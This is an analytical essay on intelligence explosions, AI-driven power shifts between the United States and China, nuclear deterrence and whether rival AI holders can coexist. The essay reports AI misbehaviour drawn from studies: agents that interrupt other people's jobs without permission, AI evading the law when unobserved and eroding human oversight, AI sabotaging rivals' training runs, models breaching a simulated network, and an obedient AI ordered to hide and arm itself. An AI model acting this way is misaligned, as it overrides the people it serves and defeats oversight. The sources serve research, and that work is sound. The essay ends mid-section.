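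Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a simple model of such growth that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI does the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The second takes one year because the AI researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The doublings keep getting shorter in this way, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If a runner-up follows the same curve six months later, the leader is twice as fast as the runner-up after three and a half years. The leader is six times as fast about five weeks before the four-year point, and 51 times as fast four days before it.

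Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. He also warns that capability has no agreed scale. In chess, for example, each doubling of a player's odds of winning adds 120 points to their rating, so the same progress looks exponential in odds and linear in points. A 64-fold advantage in computing efficiency would let the leader run 64 times as many AI workers, but it wouldn't necessarily make the leader 64 times as good at winning a war.

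### How fast AI research could become

Beren Millidge, who contrasts worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many, thinks a single winner is likely only if several conditions hold together:

- The leader's rivals are well behind when it starts to automate AI research.
- Each round of self-improvement makes further improvement easy enough that progress doesn't fizzle out.
- Capability doubles in much less time than the length of the lead.
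- The leader can convert capability into power before its rivals have had their own explosion.

Millidge leans weakly against the view that a lead in AI would become permanent. If a new model takes three to six months to train, a leader with a six-month lead can complete only one or two rounds of training before the runner-up starts. New chips and power stations take even longer to build. He admits that this argument may rely too much on how companies build AI today, since an AI that could improve its skills without retraining might advance much faster.

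Ord reaches a related conclusion mathematically. He calls the time needed for one round of improvement the *generation time*. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, so growth can be extremely fast but can't follow Solomonoff's curve to infinity. Reaching infinity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, would eventually take longer than any number of years.

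Ord thinks a plausible explosion would start with growth at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI took over the work, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Suppose capability doubles every six months at first and every month at full speed, and the runner-up follows the same path six months behind. The leader is twice as capable at first, and 64 times as capable once both are at full speed. The advantage stays at 64 times until the leader levels off, then disappears over the next six months as the runner-up catches up.

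On these assumptions, even a huge lead in capability is temporary, and the leader has to use it while it lasts. But the two sides might level off at different levels of capability. Ord lists several possible limits, including the training data, the type of algorithm and the hardware. A runner-up with worse hardware could stay behind permanently, while one with a better method could end up ahead.

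Researchers disagree about how big the acceleration would be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A six-month lead would equal a year and a half of ordinary progress at three times the recent pace, and five years at ten times the pace. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little confidence. Ord, who is more sceptical, said in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that he thought self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an explosion, though the possibility was credible enough to take seriously.

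The kind of intelligence explosion also matters. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect one driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. If the explosion also depended on better chips and more factories to make them, it would probably spread across many countries and industries, because no country makes everything the explosion would need.

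### The American lead in December 2026

Estimates from 2026 put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. A seven-month lead makes the leader 2.2 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, but would make it 128 times as capable if capability doubled every month. The estimates cover models that outsiders can test, so they would not include a stronger system that a laboratory kept to itself.

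The gap in computing power is much larger. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's exaggerates the gap, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, and Nvidia sells to customers outside the United States. But tighter export controls could leave America with the elevenfold advantage that Anthropic hopes for.

Chips could matter more in an intelligence explosion than they do now, because they limit how many AI researchers a country can run. In one growth model that Ord discusses, the speed of progress is proportional to *C*^*λ*, where *C* is computing power and *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, a country with eleven times the computing power progresses about 3.3 times as fast from the same starting point. China's lag behind the United States would then grow beyond seven months, and a gap would open even if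 the two countries had started level.

Besides distillation and foreign chips, published research has helped keep China close behind. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it showed how performance rose with the amount of computation used to answer a question. Forethought thinks this alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Governments and companies also struggle to keep out spies and hackers.

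Chinese developers also contribute a lot themselves. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma points out that two countries with equally good models wouldn't necessarily have equally strong economies, since one may be able to run far more copies of its models.

A commenter on Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world argues that catching up would get harder if progress exploded. Leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if the leader were making progress 100 times as fast as usual, secrets wouldn't reach its rivals 100 times as fast. The leader could also stop publishing and keep its best model off the market, so rivals couldn't distil it. This argument is good for ideas that people have to learn and put into practice, but it's weaker for theft of the model itself, because a spy who copies the parameters gets all the progress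 in them at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

### Attacking a rival's computers

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the second step might work. The leader interferes with its rivals' AI development, builds an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually turns that into a military one, perhaps with entirely new weapons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It describes how either the United States or China could gain or lose power as human-level AI arrives, and it doesn't assume that whichever gets there first will dominate.

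A cyberattack would probably be the quickest way for the leader to interfere with rival laboratories. Millidge imagines the leader's AI deleting a competitor's models, or planting small bugs that ruin its training runs. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders. A real laboratory would have defenders, and their AI might be only a few months behind the attacker's. The laboratory could also keep copies of its models offline.

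Sabotage might therefore delay a rival rather than stop it, but a delay could be enough. If capability doubles every month, adding six months to a six-month lead raises the leader's advantage from 64 times to 4,096 times. The runner-up could also sabotage the leader, and it has the stronger motive.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Even if China lost all its AI laboratories, it could still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. A rival that led in AI and wanted to overpower China would have to destroy those weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

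A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. This is hard because small chances of failure compound. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%.

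The defender can also make an attack harder at fairly low cost. It can build decoys, disconnect its weapons from outside networks and vary its plans by tossing a coin, since no AI can predict the result without detailed information about the toss. If sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop bombs that were smuggled in or carried by underwater drones.

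Fearon expects any damage from cyberattacks on the weapons' command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. The enemy might also have broken into the attacker's own systems, which would make any complicated operation riskier. He concedes that if only one side could find every intrusion and disable the other's communications, that side's conventional forces might gain a great deal in the short run.

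Fearon thinks these protections work even for a country without advanced AI. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the stronger side can't simply overpower the weaker one. Both have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept, and the side that cares more about the outcome may accept more.

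A strike on a nuclear arsenal can be a terrible idea even if it mostly succeeds. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* describes a hypothetical AI-assisted strike that destroys 95% of an arsenal. If the target had 600 warheads, 30 would survive, and few leaders would start a war on those terms.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost has been a bigger obstacle to a disarming strike than physics. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers might find a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived the strike. These systems are far too expensive today, but AI could make them less so by doing much of the design, engineering and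 paperwork.

Whether a missile shield works depends on the cost of each new missile compared with that of the interceptor needed to stop it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a country can cheaply overwhelm any shield by building more missiles. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the shield would work. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile.

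Judging by the article's evidence, even a tenfold cost cut looks hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper components and manufacturing, where Pimpale also expects savings, especially on military products with heavy regulatory costs.

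Time is a bigger problem for the attacker. Launching thousands of satellites and interceptors takes years, and other countries can watch it happen. A runner-up seven months behind would have equally good design tools seven months later, and could spend the remaining years building decoys and hiding its weapons. Pimpale replies that the defender would pay more for each new silo than the attacker pays to defeat it. That cost advantage lasts only while the attacker's AI stays far ahead, so the plan requires the attacker to keep its lead until construction is finished.

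A very fast explosion might give the leader a chance to strike before its rivals can adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers. Washington would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces. Progress was too slow to create that gap, but AI might deliver decades of military research at once. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that rapid progress could leave states vulnerable until they have time to adapt.

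For China and Russia, Fearon's argument seems stronger unless AI lets the leader both design and build things much faster. Runner-up countries without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea or Brazil, are in a worse position. Fearon expects AI to make armies better at taking territory from them, and they would have to rely on allies or on the leader's goodwill.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader could also try to make its rivals irrelevant by outgrowing their economies rather than attacking them. As with AI capability, the ratio between two economies stays constant if both grow at the same steady rate. American output, for example, would remain about eight times British output. Forethought argues that AI could make growth accelerate, because output could be reinvested in more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, and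 an initial lead would keep widening.

Trade makes it harder to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade without it and outgrow it. To win alone, a country would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Forethought thinks AI might raise one country's share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise to about 73%.

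The more serious difficulty is that technology spreads. AI can supply ideas, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would earn a lot by selling AI advice to a German manufacturer, for example, but the robots designed with that advice would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would reduce its own companies' sales and give its allies reason to object.

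Some members of a coalition that pulled ahead could later leave the others behind. If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members might refuse to take part for this reason, although a shared ideology or a binding commitment could reassure them.

Sytsma's model shows how a lead could compound even without an intelligence explosion. The leader's advantages in the quality of its AI and in how widely it uses AI both fade as rivals copy them. But using AI more widely provides experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. When hardware isn't scarce, the lead grows if

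*βρ* > *ab*.

Here *β* is how strongly use improves quality, *ρ* is how strongly quality increases use, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which the two advantages fade. In one of Sytsma's examples, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both advantages fade at 0.2. The lead compounds because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is greater than the product of the fade rates, 0.04. In another, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both advantages fade at 0.25. The lead disappears because the product of the feedbacks, 0.005, is far below that of the fade rates, 0.0625.

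Sytsma focuses on cases where the leader becomes 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If they start level, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. This is possible in the model, but it depends on feedbacks that nobody has measured, and Sytsma lets each of them range from 0 to 1. More practically, a follower does much better by acting while the gap is still small. If an intelligence explosion causes the gap, acting late achieves very little.

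Economic dominance wouldn't overcome Fearon's objection, because a rich country still can't safely invade a nuclear one. China could keep its territory and government even if a rival's economy grew to a hundred times the size of its own. This would be exclusion rather than conquest, but it could be permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could make every other economy negligible by comparison. Nuclear weapons deter an invasion of China because everyone believes China would use them to prevent one, but a threat to start a nuclear war over solar panels near Mercury would be much less believable.

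### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but it didn't conquer the Soviet Union or force it to stop its bomb programme. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this to ethical, political and normative constraints. The United States may also have lacked the means. The case shows that a large advantage doesn't always produce dominance, even when the runner-up is a bitter rival, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

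AI differs from the bomb in ways that favour the leader. AI can help to build its successor, whereas atomic bombs did little to speed up the design of better ones, so a four-year monopoly on advanced AI might produce a far larger lead. The leader may also be less restrained, because with obedient AI it might not need the generals, aircrews and public support that a preventive war would have required in 1948.

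In other ways today's runner-up is safer than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack before 1949, whereas China has had them since 1964. Copying is also easier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model could run it on any suitable chips.

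AI rivals will also find it harder than nuclear rivals did to tell how far ahead anyone is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the Soviet nuclear test. A new AI training method releases no airborne traces to collect. The leader might therefore strike too late, after its rival had secretly caught up, or the runner-up might learn how far behind it was only when the leader made its demands.

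## Whether rivals with advanced AI can coexist

If neither the United States nor China could turn a lead into dominance, and both kept advanced AI, they would have to live alongside each other, and probably a few other holders, for decades or longer. They might go to war, or stay at peace but compete so hard that neither could spend much on anything except growth. Or one holder, perhaps a minor one, might cause a disaster that ruins everyone.

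### War between governments that would prefer peace

Two states can end up fighting even if neither wants anything the other has. When one state arms to protect itself, its rivals become less safe, so they arm too. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*. AI fits this pattern well because the same system can often both attack and defend. A model that finds weaknesses in American networks so that engineers can fix them can also find weaknesses in Chinese ones, and Beijing can't tell from outside what Washington is using it for.

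It is hard to tell who is ahead in AI, which adds to the danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger, so both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

A shifting balance of power creates a different temptation, which writers since Thucydides have seen as a cause of war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. By fighting now, the declining state could expect to win half of it. In five years it could expect only a tenth. Fighting costs each side *c*. In five years the rising state will concede at most 0.1 + *c*, because it could do better than that by force. Leaving aside what happens in between, the declining state does better by fighting now if

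0.5 − *c* > 0.1 + *c*,

which is true when *c* is below 0.2. Both states would prefer to split the prize equally and never fight. But the rising state can't bind itself to respect that split once it is stronger, so the declining state has reason to attack a rival that has done nothing wrong.

If each side's losses from war would equal at least half the value of what is in dispute, attacking early is never worthwhile in this model, however far the balance is about to shift. The losses from a full nuclear war would be much greater than that. But a government might choose a smaller attack, such as a strike on data centres, that carries only a one in ten chance of nuclear war. If the loss from nuclear war is 1, the expected loss from the smaller attack is 0.1, low enough to make it worthwhile if it would stop the government's own decline. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in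 the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

Either side could see itself as the declining one. China might fear that an intelligence explosion in American laboratories would leave it helpless, while an American government that expected China to catch up might want to use its lead before losing it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that if a state believes a rival's AI is about to take over the world, it has the same reason to strike whether or not such an AI can be built.

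There are good reasons to think governments would not attack a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues note that many officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The nuclear deterrent is the most dependable of these restraints, because officials could suddenly start taking superintelligence seriously.

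The Cold War suggests that coexistence is safer when each side has forces that could survive an attack. According to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis before both superpowers acquired such forces in the mid-1960s. Missile submarines helped most, because nobody thought an attacker could find them all. Bostrom also imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, warheads easier to destroy and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have led to war even if the two sides had no dispute worth fighting over.

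Some ways of protecting an arsenal are less reassuring to the other side than submarines. Keeping bombers always in the air raised the risk of accidents, and enough missiles in hardened silos could threaten the enemy's own weapons. A runner-up in AI may face similar choices. Offline copies of its models would help it recover from a cyberattack without threatening anyone. Letting a machine launch its missiles would also make its deterrent harder to disable, but would be obviously risky. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

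The danger of a preventive war is probably greatest while AI is improving fastest. If progress then levels off, as Toby Ord expects even after an intelligence explosion, the balance of power stops shifting and neither side gains by attacking early. Rivals that get through the transition may therefore find it easier to keep the peace.

### Competition that leaves no room for anything else

Rivals with advanced AI would still compete if they were at peace. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that gain power and disregard people, even if most developers intend otherwise. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies these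 conditions to AI. Companies build different systems and copy the ones that do well, so the most successful designs spread.

Hendrycks compares an AI that is forbidden to break the law with one that only has to avoid being caught. The second AI has more options, so the company that uses it will tend to win. Competition may also erode human oversight. A company checks its AI's decisions carefully at first, then drops the checks after months without a mistake, because they take time and its competitors have already dropped theirs. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that refuse to hand over decisions to AI to lose out to those that do.

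Customers also select for AI they can trust, and a company that catches its AI lying may replace it. Selection can favour obedience, as it did when people bred dogs. But this pressure works only as well as people can detect bad behaviour, and it doesn't protect outsiders whom an obedient AI harms on its owner's behalf.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs conspire to seize power. They argue that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave states a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on machines for its defence has much less reason to do so.

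In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say over where the economy goes. In the worse one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Governments and companies that resist lose ground to those that don't. This can happen without any country attacking another, and the people of the leading country may do no better than those of the runner-up.

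How quickly a generous state would fall behind depends on how fast economies grow. Suppose two states begin with equal economies, and one grows a fifth more slowly because it spends more on its people. Its share of their combined output would be:

| Yearly growth of the two states | Slower state's share after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2.4% | 47% | 43% |
| 30% and 24% | 28% | 9% |

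States have competed for centuries and still spent heavily on other things. Rich democracies spend far more on pensions and health care than on their armies. The table suggests that this was possible partly because a state growing at ordinary rates can be generous for half a century and hardly lose its place. At the growth rates some people expect from advanced AI, an equally generous state would lose most of its relative weight within a lifetime.

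Kulveit and colleagues would add that much of this spending helped states compete. That explains schools well, but it is a weaker explanation for pensions and care for the dying, which do little for an army. People got those largely because they voted for them. Votes may still matter once governments no longer need workers, although Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

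A stronger reason for hope is that a state can fall behind and still keep everything it needs, as long as it stays hard to conquer. If an adequate deterrent costs 5% of its output, it can spend the other 95% as it likes, and its neighbour's faster growth matters mostly for prestige. But if the cost of the deterrent rises in proportion to the rival's economy, then in the fast-growth case a state that starts by spending 5% has to spend about 53% after 50 years. Much therefore depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in protection against attack. Rivals can coexist and still pursue different aims if defence is cheap, but otherwise they may all have to become much the same sort of society.

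*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these forecasts also assume nobody interrupts AI progress as people lose influence. Voters who see their jobs and political influence disappearing have years to object, and early in the process they still control governments. Rivalry makes it harder for a government to respond, because slowing its own AI progress means falling behind other countries.

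A singleton would remove that pressure, which is one of the better arguments for having one. But a world government with AI workers and AI police would still need its citizens as little as two rival governments would. It would have the resources to treat them generously, but nothing would force it to do so.

### The least careful holder

Rivals that avoid war and keep room for their own values still have to worry about one another's mistakes. Suppose *n* actors each hold AI that could cause a global catastrophe, and each has a probability *p* of causing one in any given year, by accident or on purpose. If the chances are independent and never change, the probability of getting through *t* years without a catastrophe is

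(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

Over 50 years, this gives:

| Yearly risk from each holder | 1 holder | 2 holders | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0% |

Doubling the number of holders raises the total risk as much as doubling the time. For a 90% chance of getting through a century, two holders would each have to keep their yearly risk to about 1 in 1,900, and ten holders to about 1 in 9,500.

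Real holders would not be equally careful, and the least careful would add the most risk. Suppose nine of ten holders each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, while the tenth has a risk of 1 in 20. The nine by themselves would have a 96% chance of getting through 50 years without one. With the tenth, the chance falls to about 7%, and further precautions by the nine would hardly raise it.

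The formula's assumptions matter, however. With any constant risk, catastrophe is certain eventually, even with a single holder, so a singleton only postpones it unless the singleton also makes the technology safer. If ten holders each start with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and reduce it by 10% every year, there is about a 90% chance that none of them ever causes a catastrophe. A singleton might also be more reckless than any of several rivals, because nobody could stop it.

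Bostrom takes the worry about careless or malicious holders furthest. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part), but there could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its *semi-anarchic default condition*. He means a world in which:

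- states can't reliably stop small groups within their borders from committing terrible crimes
- no global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict
- people and governments have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

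His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal. No single bomber could end civilisation, but among billions of people, hundreds might each want to destroy a city. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is why only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had any.

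Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is a weaker objection to two great powers having advanced AI than to everybody having it. The United States and China could each guard their own systems and might agree to stop others from building equally dangerous ones. Such an agreement would make the world safer partly by keeping countries like South Korea, Brazil and Germany dependent on the two powers. If more countries had independent access to the most dangerous AI, each would have to rely on more governments to be careful with it.

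*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, considers what happens if many people hold AI that obeys orders and can improve itself. One of them could tell their AI to hide, build automated factories and develop new weapons until it was sure of winning. Decent people would hesitate to give that order, so the worst person is likely to give it first. The essay concludes that the world could survive a handful of such systems under government control, "but not indefinitely". The closest precedent it cites is nuclear weapons, and the world has survived nine nuclear states so far.

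A commenter replied that if the first attacker can win so completely, a responsible early holder could also stop everyone else from building such systems. If it couldn't, a villain's victory wouldn't last either, because somebody would build a rival AI. The essay's author answered that responsible people might wait too long, or succeed only through great bloodshed. By this argument, fear of the least careful holder gives even a well-meaning leader a reason to disarm the others early, which is what they fear it will do.

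More holders can also mean more defenders, if they band together against an attacker as Millidge expects. If doubling the number of holders halved each one's chance of a successful attack, the total risk would stay the same. Foresight Institute compares this mutual restraint to the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another so that none needs to be trustworthy. The argument works best when every participant is small compared with the rest, but the United States and China are large, and nobody else could easily restrain either of them.

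### Making protection cheaper

One response is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Supporters call this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, where the d also stands for decentralised and democratic. In a d/acc scenario from Foresight Institute, people make the world safer by making communities harder to harm instead of putting one authority in charge. For example, neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that keep the power on when the main grid fails, and local farms supplement the usual food supply. The scenario's contributors include Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

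Defence lowers *p* in the formula. If better protection stopped nine attacks out of ten, ten times as many actors could hold the technology at the same total risk. It would also help with the other two dangers, because a country that is cheap to defend needs less growth to stay independent and has less to fear from a shift in the balance.

Defence doesn't always reassure a rival, though. A missile shield protects the people under it, but it also weakens the other side's nuclear deterrent and may tempt that side to strike before the shield is ready. Vaccines, secure software and stores of food protect people without making it much easier to attack anyone else. A runner-up that wants to calm a rivalry should prefer these, and could reasonably welcome the leader having them too.

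It is unclear how far AI can be steered towards defence. Rendall and colleagues think this may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do, but say that whether anyone can shift the balance this way needs more research. Bostrom notes that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may have no adequate defence. A reader of the d/acc scenario objected that batteries are still too expensive to store several days' worth of power, and that farms using artificial light are very inefficient. In the scenario itself, rich communities would get good backup systems while poorer ones stayed exposed. Protecting only the rich would do little against an engineered disease that could start in the least protected town and spread everywhere.

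### What happens when AI agents share a job

Two experiments published in 2026 compared groups of AI agents with a single agent in charge of everything. People could easily read the results as evidence that one decision-maker is safer than several.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. It could not do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445,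 so the agents had to decide how much to favour safety over savings.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all running the same model. For the three models with the largest gaps, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59, 36 and 35 percentage points. For two less capable models, the difference was 1 and 5 points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the teams scored 3 to 17 points worse. The model with the largest gap on the sepsis task had the smallest gap on the news task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

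The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the estimated gap across all the models fell from 24 points to 4. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

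These agents all had the same goal, whereas states have different ones. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came a little closer to rivalry by giving each agent a different person to serve. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator acting for everyone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

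Large teams did badly partly because most agents did nothing. When Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from the GPT and Qwen families were more aggressive, stopping or cutting back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Groups usually scored higher in runs with this interference, so a higher total didn't mean everyone was treated fairly.

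Simple rules often helped. In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one of them often ordered before reading a message about what somebody needed. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts, blocking the agent from ordering until it had read all its messages, and 73% then met the request, compared with 46% without the block. In a third setting, a clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, while the single coordinator's rate was 84%.

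This is weak evidence about whether states can coexist. The agents couldn't conquer one another, had no history of conflict and didn't answer to frightened voters. The comparison is also biased toward central control, because the coordinator received everyone's requests and was trying to serve them all. Few people in Beijing or Washington would expect that from a singleton controlled by the other country. The researchers could also impose a rule on every agent, but nobody can impose one on two great powers.

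The experiments are more informative about the AI that governments may use in a crisis. If American and Chinese agents were managing a confrontation at sea, one might order an attack before reading the other's message that its ships were turning back. Each government could require its own agents to read such messages before acting, and it would benefit from this rule even if it did not trust the other side.

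## Which is worth more, a shared future or a single winner's

Rivals that could coexist might still prefer to compete for everything. Suppose an actor can choose between a guaranteed half of all future resources and a 50% chance of getting all of them, with nothing if it loses. If getting all the resources is worth 1 to the actor and getting none is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.5. The value of the guaranteed half depends on what the actor wants the resources for.

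An actor that wants to fill the universe with happy people, or with monuments to its leader, may value each extra galaxy as much as the first. It values resources *linearly*, so half of them is worth 0.5, the same as the gamble, and it has no preference between the two. But most wants have diminishing returns, just as a second house adds less to a person's life than the first. If value grows with the square root of resources, half is worth about 0.71, while the gamble is still worth 0.5. An actor that could do everything it wanted with 1% of the resources would lose nothing by sharing.

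In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher Will MacAskill calls 80% of a very large pie "much more desirable" than an 80% chance of all of it. This is right for a government that wants security and prosperity for its people. A government that valued every extra slice equally would be indifferent between the two. One that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival might prefer the gamble, since an equal share would not put it ahead.

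Thinking well of the rival doesn't give a linear actor a reason to share. Suppose it values the rival's resources a fifth as much as its own. An even split is then worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. An even chance of winning everything is also worth 0.6, because losing is now worth 0.2 instead of nothing. The case for sharing therefore has to come from trade or from the dangers of the contest.

### When the two sides want different things

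In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a good life by ordinary standards and a smaller one that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way, and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, which gives it nearly everything it wants. If the Milky Way contains 95% of what the first group wants, that group should refuse any bid for sole control with less than a 95% chance of success.

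The two sides can also use the same resources for both their aims. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create a society whose members have plenty of both. If that society is 80% as good by each side's standards as the one that side would have built with all the resources, each gets 0.8.

Two groups with similar values can't always trade. Two groups that care about worship but have different gods may gain less from dealing with each other than either would from dealing with an environmentalist. Trade also does little for two linear actors with exact and incompatible plans for every galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that such actors will become common, because extremely rich people will be left with only the wants that wealth never satisfies. A deal may therefore be easier to reach early, while a modest promise still covers most of what each side wants.

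### War and threats

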